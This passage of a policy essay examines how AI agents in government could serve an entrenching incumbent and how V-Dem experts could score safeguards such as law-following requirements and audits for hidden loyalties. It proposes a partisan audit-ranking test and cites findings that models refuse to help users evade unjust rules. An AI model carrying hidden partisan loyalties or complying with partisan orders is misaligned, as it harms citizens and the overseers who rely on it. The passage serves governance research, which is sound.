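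None of these tests includes the kind of order a careful incumbent would give, one that is lawful on its face but partisan in effect. A model trained to respect rules may even be more useful to him. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. If a government used registration rules to wear down civic groups, as Russia did, such a model would enforce the rules for the ministry and refuse to help the groups get around them.

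Researchers could test for this by asking an agent to rank the same thousand tax files for audit, with an instruction from the agency head to prioritize firms that had funded a certain foundation. The foundation would be close to the governing party in half the runs and to the opposition in the other half. An agent that refused in both cases would be a real check. An agent that complied equally often in both cases would be impartial between the parties but would still serve whichever held office.

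### Safeguards, and what experts could score

Most proposed safeguards aim to restore the checks that human officials provide. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents to be "loyal to their principals, but only within the bounds of the law". Anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes government role would first have to show that it follows the law, much as the law already bars some convicted people from sensitive jobs. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that an agent should follow the law even when instructed otherwise. They and their co-authors consider law a more legitimate constraint than values that a company chooses, because elected legislatures make it.

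That argument is weakest where an incumbent writes the laws or has packed the courts. An AI agent that followed Hungarian law in 2022 could have sent the government's campaign emails, since the Constitutional Court had upheld them. The argument is stronger against selective prosecution, which is often illegal but hard to prove. An agent that handled every case would have records of the whole pattern, which no single prosecutor or taxpayer has, and could refuse on that basis if its designers had trained it to look for such patterns.

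O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim to know which laws such agents should obey or how much legal risk they should take. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than forty scholars and does not try to report a consensus. Forethought adds that government AI should not serve partisan interests, a rule that covers the lawful cases too. This is the right rule for entrenchment, but it is harder to test than law-following because someone has to decide what counts as partisan.

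Rozenshtein doubts his own proposals because a president could veto limits on AI, agencies could capture an inspector general who oversees it, and officials who must approve the software's decisions may come to approve them all. The Lawfare agenda poses its ideas as research questions, such as whether AI could report abuses to Congress automatically or whether citizens should be able to claim damages when government AI violates their rights. Some of these measures would also give a democracy index something to record.

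| Safeguard | Proposed by | What an expert could score |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the legislature before agencies deploy powerful systems | Rozenshtein | Whether a vote took place and the government waited for it |
| An independent inspector general for AI | Rozenshtein | Whether the office publishes findings and keeps its head |
| Logs as a condition of funding | DiNapoli | Whether legislators or auditors get them on request |
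| Several suppliers, and outside audits for hidden loyalties | Forethought | Whether auditors had full access |
| Proof that an agent follows the law before deployment | O'Keefe and colleagues | Little, unless the government publishes the tests |
| A right to damages | Lawfare | Whether citizens bring cases and ever win |

Public registers of AI use would help less, because an entry such as "selects returns for audit" is accurate whether or not the selection is fair. It would help more if an outside auditor ran the test with altered files every year and published the gap between governing-party and opposition donors. Five experts would then have the same figure when answering the public administration item, and would no longer have to rely on what accountants had told them.

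V-Dem would not need a new question for most of this. Its question on whether oversight bodies would investigate illegal conduct by the executive could also cover an inspector general for AI. The executive could fire the head of such an office in a day, as happened to many American inspectors general in 2025, but the firing would be public, unlike a change to the software the office inspected.
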